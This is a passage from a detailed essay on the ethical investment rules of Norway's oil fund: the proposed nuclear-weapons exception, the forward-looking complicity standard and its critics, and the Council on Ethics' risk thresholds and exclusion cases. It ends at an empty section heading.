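- The Greens' finance spokesperson, Oda Indgaard, called the proposals "completely crazy" and said that adopting them would be a total ethical collapse.
- Kirsti Bergstø, who leads the Socialist Left Party, said that the world needs more disarmament and not more investment in weapons of mass destruction. The Red Party was also critical.
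- The centrist Liberals called the nuclear proposal "enormously problematic".
- The Conservatives described the report as a good starting point, and the Progress Party was the most positive.

The governing Labour Party is divided. Fawzi Warsame, who leads its youth organisation, said that Norway can't rely on "earning money at the risk of wiping out humanity". Labour runs a minority government and needs the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget, but the parties most open to the exception are on the right. According to *Kraftige reaksjoner på oljefond-råd* (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026), the government will decide what to propose only after a public consultation.

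### Does the exception fit the "normal use" test?

The "normal use" test concerns only the weapon and its effects, but the proposed exception depends on where the producer is based. If a company in Virginia and a company in Mumbai made identical submarine hulls, the fund could own the first but not the second. The "normal use" test can't justify that difference, so the committee needs a second principle.

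One possible justification is legality. When Gjedrem presented the report, he said his committee considers it "ethical to produce nuclear weapons" within the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to ICAN's *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers*. But the treaty recognises Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states on the same terms as the United States. If production within the treaty is ethical, Chinese production is too, and the fund has no ethical reason to treat it differently. The treaty is also a weak basis for calling production ethical, because it commits all five recognised nuclear-weapon states to negotiate on disarmament.

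The other possible justification is that Norway may own the makers of weapons that protect it. This explains why the exception is limited to allies, but not why a Dutch or German company that makes parts for the same weapons should stay excluded. It could also justify much more than the committee proposes. Poland, where there are signs of new cluster munition production, is also an ally. If protecting NATO territory can outweigh the humanitarian objection to nuclear missiles, it might also outweigh the objection to Polish cluster shells.

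The committee avoids that result by requiring both conditions. Norway has joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions but not the one that bans nuclear weapons, so it can accept nuclear weapons without breaking its commitments. The combined principle is roughly that a weapon's inhumane effects do not rule out investment if the producing state may lawfully have the weapon and Norway depends on it. This position is coherent, but it overrides the "normal use" test instead of applying it. It would be clearer to say that nuclear weapons fail the test and that Norway's security justifies an exception. Gjedrem goes further than the committee by denying that there is anything unethical to excuse.

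The change may reach beyond nuclear weapons. According to Norsk Folkehjelp, the committee wants the fund to avoid only weapons that a treaty prohibits. The organisation warns that the fund could then also invest in incendiary weapons and "killer robots", because no treaty that Norway has joined bans them. On that reading, the fund would lose "normal use" as an independent test and could not exclude the makers of a new weapon until states agreed to ban it. This rule would have prevented the cluster munition exclusions of 2005.

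## Why does the standard look at future harm and not past guilt?

The "normal use" test covers only weapons. For companies that do wrong in other ways, the Graver Committee proposed a rule in 2003 that would let the fund sell a company's shares because of what the company is likely to do, but not to punish it for what it has done. The committee thought the fund should sell on ethical grounds only to avoid complicity in future wrongs, and did not want it to act as a judge.

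### Whose ethics?

The committee first had to decide whose moral views should count. Norwegians don't share a single ethical theory, and the fund also belongs to people who are not yet born, whose views nobody can know. The committee therefore looked for principles that people accept for different reasons. Most Norwegians agree that stealing is wrong, for example, whether they think so out of Christian duty or because a society full of thieves would be less happy. In the government's English edition of the committee's report, it calls this "overlapping consensus", a term best known from the philosopher John Rawls.

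The committee relied on international corporate standards that it believed most Norwegians supported, such as the UN Global Compact and the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. It did not simply copy Norwegian policy, because it saw policy as a series of political compromises that change over time.

The committee limited its list of wrongs to grave ones, such as murder, torture and forced labour, because it needed consensus. It doubted that most people would support any absolute prohibition, even one on killing. It found too little agreement to exclude arms manufacturers in general or the government bonds of particular countries, and its own members disagreed about tobacco.

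But people who all condemn forced labour can still disagree about whether a particular clothing company contributes to it. When the government appointed the Gjedrem Committee in November 2025, finance minister Jens Stoltenberg complained that it was increasingly difficult "to determine what constitutes a contribution", according to the Norwegian government's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025).

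### Influence, complicity and punishment

An investor who learns that a company is doing wrong might have any of three aims, and the Graver Committee linked each to a type of ethics. People who judge actions by their consequences will want to influence the company, those who think in terms of duties will want to avoid complicity, and those who believe in retribution will want to punish it.

The committee rejected the idea that the fund should punish companies. It gave little argument for this, but its report suggests one. If exclusion were a punishment, a company could reasonably demand proof of the offence and a proportionate penalty. The committee wanted an ethics council that could act without such proof, and it stressed that no company has a right to be in the fund.

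The committee accepted influence as a goal but thought selling shares was a poor way to achieve it. The fund then owned an average of 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the shares in its markets and could own at most 3 percent of any company. The committee did not believe such a small investor could force a company to change by selling, although bad publicity might help. It therefore chose active ownership as the way to influence companies.

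That left complicity as the reason to sell. The committee argued that if the fund sells, it must do so "to avoid complicity in unethical actions in the future". The standard looks at future harm because selling can keep an investor from becoming complicit in later abuses but can't undo its complicity in past ones.

### The bank robber's door

Someone whose help is necessary for a wrong is clearly complicit in it. The committee conceded that this rarely applies to investors, since buying shares or bonds normally gives a company no new money. It therefore used an example of complicity in which the help makes no difference. A person who holds the door open for a bank robber is an accomplice, even if the robber could easily have got out alone.

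Benefiting from a crime does not by itself make someone an accomplice. A robber's children are not accomplices, even though the stolen money pays for their upbringing. Neither is someone who sells burglar alarms, even though burglaries increase sales.

The committee thought investors were more like the person at the door. It concluded that investors may be complicit if they hold the shares or bonds of a company that is likely to do something grossly unethical, because they seek a return from the company, form a lasting connection with it and do so by choice. The other examples help explain why all three matter. The robber's children have a lasting connection to the robber and benefit from the crimes, but not by choice. The alarm seller chose a business that profits from burglary, but has no connection to the burglars.

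The committee also set two limits. Investing in a company does not make the fund complicit in:

- actions that were "impossible to anticipate or be aware of"
- circumstances over which the company "could not have any significant degree of control".

The limit on foresight protects an investor only from what it could not have found out by investigating. The committee also expected the fund to investigate more thoroughly when the possible wrong was more serious. It did not say how precisely an investor must be able to foresee a harm, which will matter for AI developers.

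The limit on control does not excuse a company for lacking full control unless it is powerless. For example, the committee did not hold companies responsible for every abuse in a brutal state where they operated. But a company could be complicit if security forces committed abuses to protect its property and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

The Council on Ethics has since described this limit more loosely. Its 2025 annual report (*Etikkrådet for Statens pensjonsfond utland*, in Norwegian) refers to matters over which the company has "limited control". That wording could excuse a company with some significant control, which the original wording does not.

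The committee also required a systematic or causal connection between the company's activities and the wrong. It wanted to exclude companies only in the most serious cases, where the company was directly responsible and nobody expected it to stop. The Council later interpreted "contribution" more broadly.

### Is the connection too thin?

One objection is that the person at the door helps the robber, while an investor who buys shares from another investor does nothing for the company. The committee's three conditions describe the investor's motives and situation, but not whether the investor helps the company.

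Nagell (2011), in *Investor responsibility and Norway's Government Pension Fund*, compares the committee's view with philosophical theories of responsibility. According to causal theories, people are responsible only for the difference they make to an outcome or its probability. On this view, the size of a shareholding matters, and the fund's holdings were small, averaging 0.8 percent across more than 8,300 companies. Nagell finds it somewhat paradoxical that a fund so determined to avoid complicity invests in so many companies and owns so little of each.

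Nagell attributes a causal theory to the committee because it required a "systematic or causal relationship". But the committee was referring to the link between a company's activities and the wrong, not the link between the fund and the company. The door example suggests that an investor can be complicit without making any difference.

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part changes nothing. Nagell points out that Kutz does not apply this to small shareholders, because they own the company without running it. In Kutz's view, they have done nothing wrong and need not sell, but should help pay to repair the harm. This is almost the opposite of the Norwegian rule, under which the fund owes nothing for past harm but should avoid taking part in future harm.

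One reply to the objection comes from the economist Alexander Cappelen, who sat on both the Graver and Gjedrem Committees, in a working paper annexed to the Norwegian government's full Norwegian edition of the report. He argues that owners help decide how a company behaves, and that a shareholder who votes for an unethical proposal is complicit even if the vote isn't decisive. That is convincing for shareholders who vote for such a proposal, but not for those who vote against it or never get to vote on it. It also doesn't explain why the fund should avoid a company's bonds, since bondholders have no vote. Bonds need a different argument, such as that buyers of newly issued bonds do give the company money.

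A better reply uses a different example, in which a robber has promised a friend a tenth of all future loot and the friend sells this claim to a stranger. The robber gets nothing from the sale and will rob banks either way. Most people would still think the stranger should not buy the claim, because the stranger would then profit from every successful robbery. A share is also a claim on future profits, but most companies earn most of their profits honestly, so it matters how central the wrongdoing is to the business. The committee listed this among the things to consider.

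This argument gives the fund a reason to refuse an investment, even if the argument is too weak to justify blaming anyone who invests. A modest reason may be enough, because the company has no right to the fund's money. But the fund also has a duty to earn money for future generations. The committee estimated that a drop of 0.01 percentage points in the return on the fund's shares would cost about 23 million kroner a year, and it saw no measurable effect on the spread of risk from excluding a few companies. If the fund excluded some of the world's most valuable companies, the same reason would have to justify a much larger sacrifice.

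### Avoiding guilt or sending a signal?

Nagell prefers a justification that gives more weight to consequences. An investor who cares only about avoiding complicity will always sell, even when keeping the shares would do more good. Nagell draws on the philosopher Anthony Appiah, who wrote about investment in South Africa under apartheid and argued that selling can help the public recognise a wrong. On this view, a large investor should consider how others will interpret its decisions, since keeping the shares may make the company's conduct seem acceptable. Nagell thinks the fund's forward-looking rules suit this purpose, because the fund can threaten a company with exclusion and reward it with readmission if it improves.

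The Graver Committee explicitly advised against using exclusion to influence companies, but it was not entirely consistent. In discussing small nuclear weapons that some members of the US Congress wanted to research, it suggested that refusing to invest in them could send a signal. An official evaluation a few years later found a similar tension. The fund excluded companies to avoid involvement in their conduct, but apparently published the recommendations to influence the companies and other investors.

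The two justifications, sending a signal and avoiding complicity, can lead to different decisions. Excluding an obscure company does little to send a signal, but it avoids complicity as much as excluding a well-known one would.

### Experts or a jury?

Sigve Tjøtta, an economist at the University of Bergen, makes a more radical criticism in *Fra ekspertetikk til folkemoral* ("From expert ethics to popular morality") (2026). He argues that the fund practises casuistry, settling new moral cases by comparing them with familiar ones. Jesuit priests were famous for this method. In 1656 the mathematician Blaise Pascal mocked them for using fine distinctions to justify almost anything, and Adam Smith later called casuistry useless.

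Tjøtta considers the comparison with the bank robber misleading, because the robbery has already happened while the company's wrongdoing is only expected. Even the person at the door may be innocent, if the robber threatened them or they didn't know about the robbery. A court would have to establish their guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

The difference in timing matters less than Tjøtta suggests. Someone who knows a robbery is about to happen can decide in advance not to hold the door. The real difference is that an investor is less certain what will happen. Tjøtta has a point about this, because the committee never specified how likely a wrong had to be, and its draft guidelines used both "unacceptable risk" and "considerable risk". But proof beyond reasonable doubt is a standard for punishment, and the committee had ruled out punishment.

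Tjøtta also asks why owning shares in a company is wrong if buying its products is not, since buying stolen goods is a crime, as is helping to steal them. The fund excludes the South African coal company Exxaro, yet Norway's embassy in Pretoria buys electricity made from coal. One answer is the committee's condition of free choice. In 2016, 91 percent of South Africa's electricity came from coal and one state company dominated the supply, so the embassy had little choice, while the fund could choose among thousands of companies. For weapons, the committee argued that a state may buy them to defend itself but owns shares in foreign arms manufacturers for profit. These answers are reasonable, but each adds another distinction, which is what Pascal complained about.

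Tjøtta would abolish the criteria. Norges Bank would propose a company for exclusion, and a new jury of twelve randomly chosen Norwegians would decide each case by secret ballot. Exclusion would require at least ten votes, and the jury would give no reasons. Tjøtta bases the proposal on Smith's view that people judge right and wrong by feelings they have developed through experience, which no set of rules can fully express. Tjøtta believes that juries would reflect the population's morals better than a small group of experts.

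In one way, this resembles what the Graver Committee wanted. Ten jurors who vote the same way for different reasons have reached an overlapping consensus, but about a particular company, not just a principle.

However, the jury would not have to base its decision on future harm. Tjøtta expects that jurors considering the British arms manufacturer BAE Systems would take Norway's historical ties with Britain into account, and sees no problem with this. Other juries might exclude a company as punishment. They would give no reasons, so nobody would know that this was the motive, and the company would not learn what it had to change.

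The outcome would also depend heavily on chance. If 80 percent of Norwegians favoured an exclusion and jurors voted independently, at least ten of the twelve would vote for it only about 56 percent of the time. With 70 percent support, the figure would be about 25 percent.

### What looking ahead means in practice

Under the forward-looking rule, past abuse counts only as evidence of what a company will do next. It is often good evidence, because a company that has used forced labour for years will probably continue unless something changes. But a company that once did something terrible can stay in the fund if it is unlikely to do so again, which the victims may reasonably find unjust.

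A company's past merits don't count either. Exxaro was founded in 2006 to transfer mining assets to black South Africans, whom apartheid had shut out of business ownership. According to Tjøtta, this history was irrelevant when Norges Bank excluded the company for mining coal.

Exclusion should end when the reason for it no longer exists. The committee argued that an investor no longer contributes to unethical conduct once the company has acted to prevent it from happening again. For example, Nagell notes that the fund excluded the South African mining company DRDGold over the risk of environmental damage and later lifted the exclusion. Even if a company promised to improve, the committee thought exclusion could still be appropriate if there was doubt about whether it was able and willing to do so.

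The rule also means that a company with a clean record can fail the test, because an investor can be complicit in a company's first wrong. The Graver Committee wrote that exclusion does not necessarily accuse a company of having done anything unethical, and that the fund might exclude a company as a precaution if the possible wrong was very serious. Yet it also wrote that the fund needs a sound factual basis for assuming that a company "has been guilty of unethical actions". The best way to reconcile these passages is probably to read the last one as describing the usual case, in which past conduct is the main evidence.

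Because the decision is based on a forecast, the committee did not require certainty. The disadvantage is that the fund may exclude a company for something it would never have done. Such mistakes are hard to discover because a risk can be real even if the harm never happens.

It is also hard to convince the public that exclusion is not an accusation, especially when the published reasons describe past abuses in detail. Tjøtta warns that people may think Norway is calling a company's owners, employees and customers immoral. The committee answered that an exclusion means only that the risk is higher than the Norwegian state will accept for its fund, but it did not put a number on that risk.

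## How does the Council decide that a risk is unacceptable?

The Council on Ethics uses a set procedure, a short list of factors and its earlier cases rather than a numerical limit. The interim guidelines of November 2025 changed what happens at the end of a case, but the Council still selects and investigates companies in much the same way.

### From news report to recommendation

Many cases begin with a news report. One monitoring service looks for companies that make banned products and another for companies accused of misconduct.

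News coverage is uneven. More than half of the companies in the fund are based in Asia, but they account for only 18 percent of the value of its shares, and the monitoring services concentrate on the larger Western companies that most investors care about. The Council therefore also looks for risky companies itself. For example, it maps companies that operate in nature conservation areas and returns to problems that have led to exclusions before, such as shipbreaking in certain countries. In 2025 it reviewed 44 casino and gambling companies for the risk of money laundering and picked three for closer investigation.

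The Council assesses every company identified under the product-based criteria. There are too many conduct cases to assess them all, so it first sorts them by the seriousness and scale of the alleged violation, the company's connection to it and the likelihood that it will continue. Pablo Valverde of the Council's secretariat described an earlier version of this sorting, and mentioned the reliability of the information as another factor, in an interview for *ESG Viewpoint* (2012). The interview was conducted by RepRisk, a firm that supplied the Council with news reports. In 2011 the Council gave an initial assessment to 160 of the 720 cases its consultants reported, up from 70 of 830 in 2010.

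For the cases it pursues, the secretariat talks to experts, searches open sources and sometimes hires consultants to inspect factories and interview workers. In the Gulf states such visits are too dangerous, so it relies on the media and credible organisations. It usually investigates working conditions at several companies in the same industry or country at once, which lets it calibrate its findings. It also sends the company questions early in the investigation.

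Companies often ask to meet the Council after seeing its draft recommendation. They can then correct mistakes or show that they have changed. According to RepRisk's interview, such changes affect the Council's view of future risk, although the Council contacts companies mainly to gather information and not to reform them.

### The numbers for 2025

Few cases end in a recommendation, as figures from the Council on Ethics show:

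| 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Companies in the fund at the end of the year | 7,201 |
| Companies under assessment | 363, in 395 cases |
| Companies the Council contacted | 76 |
| Companies it met | 24 |
| Companies it recommended excluding | 17 |

The Council looked at about one company in 20 and recommended excluding about one in 420. The companies in each row do not all come from the row above, since the 76 probably include six that the fund had already excluded and that wanted the Council to reconsider.

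Of the 395 cases, 261 were new that year. The Council dropped 174 of these without giving Norges Bank any advice or information. Another eight led to a recommendation to exclude, and one to a risk assessment under the interim guidelines. Most of the remaining 78 were presumably still open at the end of the year.

Thirteen of the 17 exclusion recommendations were about conduct. Six of these concerned business links to the West Bank, one concerned corruption, and the other six concerned Indigenous peoples' rights, environmental damage or both.

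The low share of exclusions does not by itself show that the Council is lenient, because many cases come from broad searches, such as campaigners' lists of companies with any link to Israeli settlements, past or present. The fund's guidelines require a close, current connection, so most companies on such a list were unlikely to qualify for exclusion. The Council's capacity may also matter, since it took on 102 new cases in 2023 and 261 in 2025 with the same nine people in its secretariat.

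### What the Council weighs

The Council considers five things in a conduct case:

- how serious and extensive the norm violation is
- how closely the company is tied to it
- how likely it is to continue, or to occur at all
- what the company has done to prevent it
- how willing the company is to share information.

The Council has no formula for combining these factors, and a company can have a bad record on one of them and still stay in the fund. In 2025, for example, the Council began investigating shoe manufacturers in countries where labour abuses are common. By the end of the year it had examined a few of these companies and found no abuses severe enough to justify exclusion. Most companies the fund has excluded over working conditions had coerced their workers in some way, subjected them to serious harassment or damaged their health.

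The Council on Ethics says two problems recur in most cases. One is whether it has reliable information that it can verify. The other is whether the company is closely enough connected to the violation, which is hardest to judge when someone other than the company commits it.

### How close is close enough?

The most detailed guidance on closeness comes from the second official committee, the Mestad Committee. *Values and Responsibility* (2020), an English summary of its report, argues for a high threshold because exclusion can have major consequences for the company, whose faults become public, and because the fund loses an investment opportunity. The threshold depends on both the seriousness of the violation and the company's connection to it, so the fund may exclude a company that is directly responsible for a violation in less serious cases than one that contributes to someone else's.

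"Contribution" has its everyday meaning here. A company can contribute to a violation without being criminally complicit, and even if the violation would have happened without its help. *Verdier og ansvar* (2020), the Mestad Committee's full report, says a company can become close to a business partner's violation if its acts or omissions lead to, facilitate or encourage it. The committee added that a weaker connection may be enough when a violation is particularly serious and foreseeable.

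The committee gave the example of a hydropower dam that will cause severe environmental damage or grave human rights abuses. The owner bears the main responsibility because it has in effect ordered the violations. The construction company is also directly involved and has its own duty to check for harm and limit it. Suppliers of cement, steel or turbines contribute to varying degrees, depending on how essential their part is, how much care can reasonably be expected of them and whether they could foresee the damage.

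A bank that finances the dam also supplies something the project needs. The Mestad Committee distinguished between a loan for the dam itself, where the bank can see the plans and write conditions into the contract, and an ordinary loan to the company that owns it. A bank that could have demanded safeguards for the project but didn't may be contributing to the damage. Its connection is even closer if the owner would struggle to find the money elsewhere. For ordinary loans, the committee thought the threshold for excluding a bank over its client's conduct should be high.

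Two invented cases show how the scale works. In the first, a canning company runs a factory where it keeps the passports of 200 migrant workers until they have paid off their recruitment fees. If the company shows no sign of stopping, the Council could well recommend exclusion because the company commits the abuse itself, even though nobody has died and far worse things happen in wars. In the second, a supermarket chain buys a little of the factory's fish. The chain has a link to the same abuse but would almost certainly stay in the fund.

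In the other case, a manufacturer sells ordinary trucks to an army, which uses some of them to drive villagers from their homes. If the manufacturer had no reason to expect this, its connection is probably too weak. But suppose UN investigators then document expulsions and killings for two years, and the manufacturer signs a new contract anyway. The trucks are the same, but the violation is now extremely serious and easy to foresee, so the weaker connection may be enough. If the manufacturer also starts adapting the trucks to carry prisoners, the connection becomes closer.

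The Council on Ethics makes similar distinctions in real conflicts. It asks how important the company's activities are in making the violation possible, whether the company makes only sporadic deliveries, and whether it has adapted its products for the conflict.

Cases with long supply chains are harder to decide. In most of the supply-chain cases that the Council had assessed by 2020, the company was at most two steps away from the abuse and had some control over production. The Mestad Committee saw no reason to rule out cases with longer chains if the company's contribution to the abuse was clear. It gave the example of a company that is a major buyer of a product often produced with child or forced labour and has done nothing to investigate or prevent it.

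The sliding scale gives considerable guidance on how to trade off seriousness against closeness, but it doesn't settle how probable a future violation must be. One company might be certain to cause moderate harm, while another has a small chance of causing a catastrophe. Multiplying probability by severity could rank the two, but the Council does not publish such calculations and usually lacks the data for them.

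### When the science is uncertain

In environmental cases, the Council sometimes relies on the precautionary principle, which has several versions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* presents them as one proposal for making decisions when important information is missing and the stakes are high. All share the idea that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify doing nothing about a serious threat.

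Tropical rainforest is the Council's main example. A company that wants to clear forest for a mine may plan to replant it afterwards, but scientists are often very unsure whether the ecosystem can recover. If the area has high conservation value and the damage could be large or long-lasting, the Council may find the risk unacceptable, even if the authorities have approved the project. In that case the uncertainty counts against the company, because the Council does not treat the hope of recovery as a safeguard.

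In these cases, the Council knows which company will clear the forest and roughly where, and only the recovery is in doubt. It has been more cautious when it does not know what the company is doing. In 2025 it examined large producers and users of PFAS, long-lasting chemicals that can build up in people and animals. It closed the investigation because it could not find out exactly which substances the companies made or in what quantities, and so could not tell whether some did more harm than others. In cases about oil production, it has also struggled to link a company's emissions directly to local people's illnesses.

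A precautionary principle cannot replace a threshold. The philosophy paper *Ethical problems of precautionarity* notes that a demand for precaution does not settle what counts as proof or as an unacceptable risk. It also raises the problem that people lose the benefits of a new technology while they wait for proof that it is safe enough. This is a serious argument against an overcautious regulator, but it applies less to the fund, because selling shares in a mining company does not normally stop a mine the way refusing a permit does. An investor can therefore reasonably be more cautious than a regulator, though its future beneficiaries may lose some of their return.

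### Promises, practice and silence

Companies often have good written policies against forced labour and corruption, but in the Council's experience they don't necessarily follow them. The Council therefore asks for risk assessments, whistleblower reports, action plans and evidence that the company has carried the plans out. It also considers whether senior managers support these efforts and whether the people who run the factories or mines feel responsible for them. A policy that consultants wrote and nobody on site uses is weak evidence that anything will change.

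This is why visits and interviews have been so important in labour cases. When the Council investigated companies in India whose workers were almost all internal migrants, it found that hardly any had a formal contract, that they had to work long hours and that women suffered serious harassment, none of which it could have established by reading the companies' policies.

Practical changes count in a company's favour. In 2025, for example, the Council reported progress at two companies that were under observation because of their partnership with a state-owned telecoms company in Myanmar. Both had separated themselves from the telecoms company organisationally and financially, and had begun to check regularly for human rights risks.

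According to the Mestad Committee, a company's refusal to answer questions can help make a risk unacceptable if the danger of gross violations is already high enough. If silence never counted against a company, the most secretive companies would have an advantage over those that cooperate. But silence can have innocent explanations. Companies that work on nuclear weapons, for instance, are normally not free to discuss the details. The committee said the Council should normally have specific information about each company. The Council should rely on general risk only in exceptional cases, and should not exclude a whole industry or group of companies on that basis.

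The Council on Ethics calls the assessment of future risk "the most difficult aspect" of corruption cases. It looks for companies that have had several cases of a certain size, then examines what they have done to prevent new ones and whether their systems work in practice.

Bribery's secrecy is probably one reason for the difficulty. Satellite images can show whether a company is still clearing forest, but a bribe to a doctor may look like a lecture fee or a consulting contract. A year without new allegations could mean that the company has stopped paying bribes or has become better at hiding them. Old cases can also be a poor guide, because companies often make major changes after a scandal, and the authorities may have given them a strong reason to.

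The same difficulty arises with money laundering. In 2025 the Council considered a large international bank that US authorities had fined a record amount the year before. Such a fine normally gives a bank a strong incentive to improve, but investigators had also found systematic failings in this bank's culture, which can take a long time to correct. The Council recommended observation, which it uses more often for financial crime than for other violations. This is sensible when a company's reforms are real but nobody yet knows whether they will work.

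### Is a threshold without a number arbitrary?

Critics can reasonably object that "unacceptable" means whatever five Council members think it means. Another five might weigh the same facts differently, and a company cannot work out in advance whether it will pass. Political pressure could also shift the threshold without any change to the text. In 2025 the Council faced heavy public criticism over the war in Gaza, and its chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, stressed that it had followed the guidelines and the guidance that parliament had endorsed, "not … opinions expressed in the public debate".

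A numerical threshold would not remove the Council's discretion. Suppose the guidelines set the limit at a 20 percent chance of a serious violation within five years. The Council would then have to decide whether a company with three old bribery cases and a new compliance department had a 15 or a 25 percent chance of paying bribes again. It has no good statistics for such an estimate, so its members would exercise discretion in estimating the probability rather than in deciding how much risk is acceptable. They would still have to judge which violations were serious. The fund can use numerical limits for coal because companies' output and generating capacity are measurable.

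A better safeguard is to make the Council explain its recommendations publicly, as it did until November 2025. The Mestad Committee called the Council's published recommendations thorough and verifiable, and considered them unique internationally. Because anyone could compare them, the Council would have trouble justifying a decision to spare one company for keeping workers' passports after recommending that another be excluded for the same thing. Investigating several companies in one industry together has a similar effect, because the Council can see which abuses are common there and which stand out.

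This is a good but incomplete reply to the charge that decisions are arbitrary, because the Council published full reasons only for cases that ended in action. To locate a threshold, an outsider would also need to see the cases that fell just below it, and the Council usually mentions those only briefly in its annual reports, without naming the companies.

Comparing cases with precedents also makes decisions consistent, but not necessarily right. A council could be consistently too strict or too lenient, and only parliament or the Ministry could correct that, by changing the rules. Comparison also helps less with new kinds of harm, which have no close precedents. The Council on Ethics accepts that unforeseen situations will always arise and that it has to resolve them within the existing framework.

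International standards may become more important in future. According to LO (2026), finance minister Jens Stoltenberg has stressed that the new ethical framework, planned for 2027, will be based on the UN's principles on business and human rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. Under the existing system, the Council may not take its threshold directly from either document. Both mainly describe how responsible companies and investors should behave. They can help the Council decide what counts as a wrong and what precautions to expect, but not how much remaining risk should lead to exclusion.

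### What the public no longer sees

When the Council finds a risk unacceptable under the interim guidelines, it sends Norges Bank a "risk assessment" that neither body publishes. The Council intends to use the same threshold as before. It can still compare new cases with old ones internally, but outsiders can no longer check whether it does. The Council now adds to the public record of where the threshold lies only when it publishes advice to readmit a company or end an observation.

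The change also affected cases that the Council had already finished. If the Bank had not decided on a recommendation by 7 November, the recommendation became information for the Bank's ownership work. The Council issued recommendations on 19 companies in 2025, and the public has seen the reasons for only eight.

The Bank is also harder to hold to account. It may now talk to the company, vote against its board or sell the shares as part of its ordinary management, and outsiders won't know what the Council found. Even a sale might not reveal much. The Mestad Committee noted in 2020 that the Bank had sold its shares in 282 companies since 2012 because of governance and sustainability risks, without naming them.

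Other companies also lose guidance, because they could learn what to avoid from a detailed recommendation about a competitor's mine or factory. Nine months after the change, Gjerde and Andreassen (2026) reported in *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst* that Cecilie Hellestveit, the specialist in the law of war who left the Council in November 2025, believes Norway has lost power as a driving force for ethical investment.

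## Has the fund excluded companies for harm that had not yet happened?

In 2025 the fund excluded the French mining group Eramet largely because of future harm, although Eramet's mine in Indonesia had already been clearing rainforest for more than five years. In two other cases, where almost all of the harm lay in the future, the Council on Ethics recommended exclusion but the fund kept its shares.

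Every decision under the conduct-based criteria involves a prediction. Sometimes the Council extrapolates from a company's record. For example, a factory that has kept its workers' passports for years will probably keep doing so. The Council can also forecast a harm that the company has not yet caused, such as the loss of a forest that is still standing, but it then has to rely on the company's plans and on what has happened in similar places. Many cases involve both kinds of prediction. The table starts with the cases that depended most on forecasting.

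| Companies | What had already happened | What the Council feared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repsol and Reliance (2010) | Oil exploration, with no confirmed contact with isolated people | Contact, followed by deadly disease | No decision, and the Council withdrew its advice in 2014 |
| South32 and Rio Tinto (2024) | Decades of mining nearby | Clearing of 64 km² of intact rainforest | Active ownership |
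| Eramet (2025) | 27 km² of mine development | Much more clearing, and contact with isolated people | Exclusion |
| Two partners of a Myanmar telecoms company (2023) | Military abuses, and a partnership with the state | Abuses that rely on phone surveillance | Observation |
| Cognyte (2022) | Reports that states had spied on critics and minorities with its products | More of the same | Exclusion |

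### A forest that was still standing

The most certain forecast was about a mine in the Brazilian Amazon. In November 2024 the Council on Ethics recommended excluding two mining companies that own part of it, in *Recommendation to exclude South32 Ltd from the Government Pension Fund Global* (2024) and *Recommendation to exclude Rio Tinto PLC and Rio Tinto Ltd* (2024). Their joint venture, Mineração Rio do Norte, has mined bauxite, the raw material for aluminium, in a national forest since the late 1970s. The mine already occupied 186 km², and the company planned to open five new plateaus from 2026. The expansion would take up about 100 km² and completely clear 64 km² of it.

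Nobody doubted that mining would destroy the trees, because bauxite lies in a thin layer a few metres down and miners have to remove all the vegetation and soil above it. The venture's own impact study mapped the plateaus and recorded 1,241 species of trees, shrubs, and plants that grow on other plants. South32 put the area at 6,446 hectares, which matches the 64 km² figure.

South32 and the Council on Ethics disagreed about how much the forest loss mattered. South32 pointed out that it was about 1.5 percent of the national forest, which adjoins 12 million hectares of continuous native forest. The expansion was legal, and the venture followed a recognised procedure for avoiding damage where possible and then limiting, repairing or offsetting the rest. The Council accepted that this procedure would reduce the damage somewhat, but cited research showing that a cleared rainforest may take hundreds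 of years to regain its original mix of species and that Amazon mines have led to deforestation up to 70 km away. It concluded that companies should stay out of intact parts of the Amazon.

South32 also argued that it did not run the mine, and that its own policy of "no net loss" of biodiversity did not bind the venture. These arguments made no difference, because the Council holds every partner in a joint venture responsible for what the venture does.

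Norges Bank announced on 11 May 2025 that it would not exclude South32, according to the Council on Ethics. Instead, it asked its investment arm to work with both companies over five to ten years on reducing serious environmental damage, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Decisions on special ownership dialogue and exclusion*. The expansion is due to start in 2026, and if it goes ahead on schedule, the venture could clear much of the forest while the Bank is still talking to its owners. The venture was still seeking to expand in December 2025, according to Potter's *Brazil* (2025), which covers complaints that the venture had not properly consulted nearby communities.

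### Victims nobody had confirmed

The Council on Ethics had made a bolder forecast in 2010, about harm to people whose presence was uncertain. The Spanish company Repsol and the Indian company Reliance Industries were looking for oil in block 39, an area of almost 8,900 km² in the Peruvian Amazon. Indigenous groups who avoid all contact with outsiders may have used the same forest. They have no immunity to common infections such as colds and chickenpox. In earlier cases, a third to a half of a tribe had typically died within five years of first contact, according to the Council's recommendation, *Tilrådning 1. desember 2010* (2010, in Norwegian).

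The mere presence of the companies' workers could cause such deaths. Repsol originally planned to cut 1,000 km of narrow lines through the forest for seismic surveys, build 250 helicopter pads and employ 475 people. It later reduced the length of the lines to 590 km, but in May 2010 the Peruvian authorities approved another 454 km.

The evidence that isolated people lived in the block was indirect. Indigenous organisations had collected about 70 reported sightings over 50 to 60 years, many of them second-hand. Ecuador had set up a reserve for isolated groups on its side of the border, next to block 39, and members of such a group had been seen near the border as recently as August 2010. These groups are nomadic and move across borders. But scientists studying wildlife along the survey lines for Repsol had found no trace of them, and Peru's supreme court found the existing studies unconvincing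 either way.

Reliance argued that the people did not exist, so their rights could not be at risk. Repsol thought their existence extremely unlikely and said its contingency plan would protect them if they did exist. The Council found the plan inadequate. Three witnesses had to confirm a sighting before workers reported it, and a staff member was then supposed to try to talk to the people, although such contact could kill them.

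The Council concluded that isolated people were probably present. It blamed the uncertainty on the lack of proper field studies, which neither Peru nor the companies had commissioned, and decided to "let this count against those who gain from the question remaining unresolved". Counting uncertainty against a company is sensible when the company could have found out the truth and chose not to. It is less reliable for judging whether the harm will occur, because a missing study is not evidence that anyone lives in the forest. Repsol complained that excluding it as a precaution would still link it publicly to human rights violations and unfairly damage its reputation.

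### Why the Ministry did not exclude Repsol

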